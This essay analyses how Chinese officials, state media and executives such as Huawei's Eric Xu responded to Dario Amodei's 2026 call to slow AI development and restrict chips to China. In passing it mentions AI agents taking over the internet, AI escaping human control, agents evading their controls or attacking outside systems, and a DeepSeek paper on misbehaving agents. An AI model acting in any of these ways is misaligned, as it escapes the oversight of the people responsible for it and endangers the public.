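On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers had already warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

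In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected these measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, a line that Chinese newspapers were quick to quote. But he also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation.

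A founder in Beijing might have accepted slower development everywhere and still objected to the chip controls, because endorsing the whole essay would have meant asking the United States to cut off the founder's own supply of computing power.

Many Americans also rejected a slowdown. President Trump dismissed the calls that weekend, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said there was no real conflict between safety and speed. These men reject a slowdown without needing a filing number from the CAC, so people can take that position without pressure from Beijing.

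### Which ministry said what

Party newspapers were the first to reply. On the afternoon of 13 September, *Beijing Daily*, which belongs to the city's Party committee, published a commentary calling the essay a Cold War script. *Global Times* used nearly the same phrase in an editorial that day and accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from AI governance. It didn't deny that AI is dangerous, but argued that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

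The government replied on Monday 14 September, at the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing. A reporter asked about the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down, and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, which gives the question in full. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered both parts together. In Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest, and that all countries should promote open and inclusive AI that does good.

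Guo's Chinese wording is vaguer than "fear-mongering". He criticised people who spread various "threat narratives", which could mean stories about AI as a threat, stories about China as a threat, or both. Most news reports described his answer as a rejection of the slowdown, which is a fair reading in context, but he said nothing about pace and didn't say that Chinese companies should stop talking about danger.

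The Commerce Ministry was almost certainly responding to the American security agencies' advisory on distillation when it made a harsher statement that some coverage presents as a reply to Amodei's essay. Stan writes that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. Those words closely match the ministry's statement of 9 September, which answered the advisory and came three days before the essay appeared. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News treats the two replies separately.

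AI companies need export licences from the Commerce Ministry but no comparable permission from Guo's ministry, the Foreign Ministry, which therefore has less direct leverage over them. An executive might still assume that Guo spoke for the whole government, particularly since Party newspapers had taken a similar line the day before.

### Official warnings without a slowdown

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay about the dangers of AI on the same weekend as Amodei's. He named six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Chen also wanted China to speed up building a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

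Xi Jinping had already raised the subject in July, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One interpretation in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of scholars' comments on the speech, focuses on his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Inherent risks would come from the AI system itself, which suggests that Xi may be more worried than before about models behaving unpredictably. Two words are weak evidence for this, and the scholars present it only as a possibility.

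The same discussion shows why official talk of human control needs careful reading. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theory journal published an essay that appeared to define human control broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. A society could lose that kind of control even if every AI model followed its instructions, for example if officials stopped checking the advice AI gave them. Western debates about human control more often concern a superintelligent system that nobody can stop. A Chinese executive who repeats the official phrase may therefore mean something different from what a foreign listener understands.

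Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips and wants to sell more of them to China, told an American audience in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom. He may be roughly right about the tone if he meant public predictions that the world will end. But his claim is out of date as a description of official opinion, since the CAC had warned a year earlier that AI might escape human control.

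Chinese officials prefer to manage the risk while development continues. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) describes a programme of rapid deployment alongside mandatory standards and security assessments. The programme covers dangers such as agents that get around their controls or attack outside systems, and a mandatory national standard for agent safety is in preparation. The position is coherent, because someone can believe that AI may escape control and still refuse a slowdown whose proposer says it will widen a rival's lead. Its weakness is that the existing test for launching a model doesn't cover loss of control, so how well the programme addresses that danger depends heavily on what the new standard requires.

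Beijing also had a diplomatic reason not to concede anything that week. American and Chinese officials were planning talks on the risks of advanced AI, and Xi was due to meet Trump on 24 September. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. A Chinese chief executive who publicly endorsed Amodei's plan in those ten days would have weakened the government's negotiating position.

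### Eric Xu's answer

At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, a reporter asked Xu about the American calls. Xu said American developers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are, so they might perceive risks that developers in China cannot. Chinese developers, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. He also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its dangers.

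Huawei published a text of the session on 5 October, and the Chinese technology site IT Home reported Xu's answer from it two days later. The Chinese version differs slightly from the English that Reuters quoted. In the Chinese, Xu says the Chinese market's sense of AI risk "may be weaker" than the American one, which is milder than saying that Chinese developers cannot perceive the risk. He is firmer on speed, saying that developers "need to" go faster, without the "maybe" in the English. He also says that most Chinese models are open, which makes their progress fairly transparent, and that AI should at least do good rather than evil.

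An interpreter could easily have introduced small differences like these. It is more telling that Huawei released the answer eighteen days after Xu gave it, with its central claim intact. The company's press staff had time to notice that their chairman had described Chinese AI as less advanced, and evidently didn't think the remark worth removing.

The published answer matches the official position on some points and departs from it on others.

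| Point | Officials and state newspapers | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Are the American warnings sincere? | The Foreign Ministry criticised "threat narratives"; Global Times described a cover for profit and for containing China | American labs may perceive dangers that others can't |
| How advanced are Chinese models? | The Commerce Ministry said in July that some of their capabilities already lead | They have to improve before their makers can feel the same risks |
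| Should development slow down? | The Foreign Ministry didn't mention pace; Global Times attacked the idea | Chinese developers should speed up |
| What should be done about risk? | Manage it with standards and tests, and develop AI "for good" | Balance development and risk, and make sure AI does good |
| Is openness valuable? | Yes | Yes; it makes Chinese progress easier to see |

The first two rows show the clearest differences. In a statement on 27 July, the Commerce Ministry rejected American accusations of copying partly by pointing to the strength of Chinese models, especially in writing the visible parts of websites and apps. On 16 September, the day before Xu spoke, a Global Times article quoted a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7% ahead overall. The article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), attributed the American calls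 to anxiety about China catching up. Xu instead treated the fear as something that better-equipped people might have good reason to feel.

He also said that business people all hoped the two countries could live together in peace and that neither government would interfere in the market, according to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal*. Though bland, the remark applies to Beijing as well as Washington.

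### A researcher who did mention the censors

A DeepSeek employee outside its management gave a much less guarded reply. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently, published a personal blog post about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. The post spread widely, and Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

Liu imagined two futures. In one, AI frees people from much of their work and leads to communism. In the other, a few technology companies control most resources and only a small minority can use the best AI. He expected AI to match his own skill within a year. He compared the industry to an arms race that he couldn't leave, because rival companies would make his work obsolete even if he did. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

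Liu broke off partway through this, saying he was worried the post wouldn't get past the censors. Writers rarely admit to self-censorship so plainly, but he stopped while describing communism, the good future, and then described the bad one at length. For Liu, at least, Party ideology seems to have been a more delicate subject than the harm AI could do. He was also worried about censors blocking a post, and he didn't mention officials holding up a DeepSeek filing.

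Liu's post also suggests that Chinese employees don't express hostility to Anthropic only to please officials. His distrust seems personal and follows from his fear that a few companies will own the best models. He and Global Times both criticised Anthropic, but he was much more worried about where AI was heading.

### Did dependence on approvals shape the answer?

The simplest form of the theory, in which executives repeat the official line, fits Xu poorly. If he had mainly wanted to please officials, he could have repeated the state newspapers' charge that the slowdown was a plot against China. He used none of their accusations and contradicted their account of how close Chinese models were to American ones.

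Xu may still have known that officials would tolerate his reasoning because they liked his conclusion. His call for speed, his balance between development and risk, and his hope that AI will do good are all politically safe. We can't tell from his answer whether he privately agreed with Amodei, but if he did, he had good reason not to say so three days after the Foreign Ministry's reply.

Huawei isn't applying to list its shares and has less to lose from a slow approval than a start-up does, so Xu's frankness about Chinese weakness doesn't show that Moonshot's founder could have been as frank while waiting for permission to list. Silence from Moonshot or DeepSeek that month would have been particularly hard to interpret, because both also reportedly faced the CAC's investigation into data leaks.

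Comparing Xu with the American executives is somewhat unfair, because Amodei, Musk and Altman spoke before Trump rejected their position, while Xu spoke after the Foreign Ministry. A fairer comparison would need a Chinese executive who responded before any official did. Executives had about a day to do that before the first Party commentary appeared on Sunday afternoon.

### Can Chinese labs see the danger?

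Xu's own explanation has support from outside Chinese companies. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the Wall Street Journal that AI is advancing faster in the United States, so people in American labs "may see more dangerous things". *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) presents her remarks alongside Xu's.

The Stanford figure seems to be a problem for both of them, because if the best models are within 3% of each other, it is hard to see why only one side would find them frightening. Part of the answer is that public rankings compare released models, and a lab's most alarming results may come from models it is still testing. Xu presumably meant this when he said that only the Americans know how advanced their models are. A lab with more computing power can also run more agents for longer and give its safety researchers more to test, so it would probably notice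 more rare failures even if the models were equally capable.

DeepSeek published its paper on its misbehaving agents in the same month, so "cannot perceive" overstates the difference. Chinese labs can also read American reports and learn from dangerous experiments without repeating every one.

That last point shows a gap in Xu's argument. If American labs can see a danger that Chinese labs can't, one reasonable response is for Chinese labs to take the American warnings seriously and prepare. Another is to build more powerful models until they can see the danger too, which is a poor plan if the danger is irreversible. Qian's quoted words support the claim that Americans see more, but they don't by themselves support the call to speed up, so something else must explain why Xu moved from that claim to that call.

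### What Chinese companies stood to gain

The most obvious possible explanation for Xu's advice is that it serves Huawei's interests and China's. Huawei is the main domestic supplier of the computing equipment that trains Chinese models, so it would profit if developers took the advice. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, had just told new employees that AI was among the company's biggest growth opportunities, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026). Huawei also expects as many as 900 billion active AI agents by 2035.

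Huawei's interest in chip controls is less straightforward. Reuters attributes Huawei's large share of a $50 billion Chinese market to the American controls that have kept Nvidia's best chips out since 2023. Maintaining those controls, as Amodei proposes, would protect Huawei from its strongest competitor, but his proposal to withhold chipmaking equipment would hurt it, because the company already can't make enough chips to meet demand at home. A company like Moonshot, which buys computing power instead of selling it, has more reason to oppose both.

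Almost any country that is behind in AI has a national interest in objecting to a general slowdown. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind American ones, and both countries agree to develop AI at half the current speed. Chinese developers would then need sixteen months to reach today's American level. Supporters of a slowdown want that extra time so that safety research can catch up, but someone in Shenzhen may see it as agreeing to stay in second place for longer.

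A founder with purely commercial motives might also have supported Amodei, because Chinese companies would catch up sooner if only American labs slowed down. The controls on chips and distillation made supporting him much less attractive.

Chinese commentators applied the same reasoning to the Americans. Global Times noted that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a record share sale, and that the company was still signing enormous contracts for computing power. Its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. Liu said companies gain policy influence and a higher valuation when people see their technology as decisive for national security.

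Liu Shaoshan's point about incentives is sound, but a financial motive doesn't make a warning false. If it did, Xu and Huang would also be wrong simply because Huawei and Nvidia have products to sell. Liu added that the long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously.

### Facts that separate the explanations

Xu's refusal to back a slowdown fits all three explanations, so it doesn't favor any of them. The same would be true if every other Chinese chief executive had refused. The chip controls probably meant that endorsing Amodei's essay would hurt most Chinese companies more than it helped them, whatever officials thought of it.

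Xu volunteered that Chinese developers were behind, which is more informative than his refusal. He had little to gain politically from admitting this, and it is the part of his answer that best supports a real difference in exposure to danger. It also matches what Liang Wenfeng privately told investors in May. Xu may still have had a commercial motive, because a country that is behind needs more of Huawei's equipment.

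A slowdown proposal without the chip controls would test these explanations better. If the controls were the main obstacle, some Chinese executives should support it, or at least discuss it sympathetically. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to pace AI development would show whether executives change their minds together once officials do, but only if there were a record of what the executives were saying just before it.
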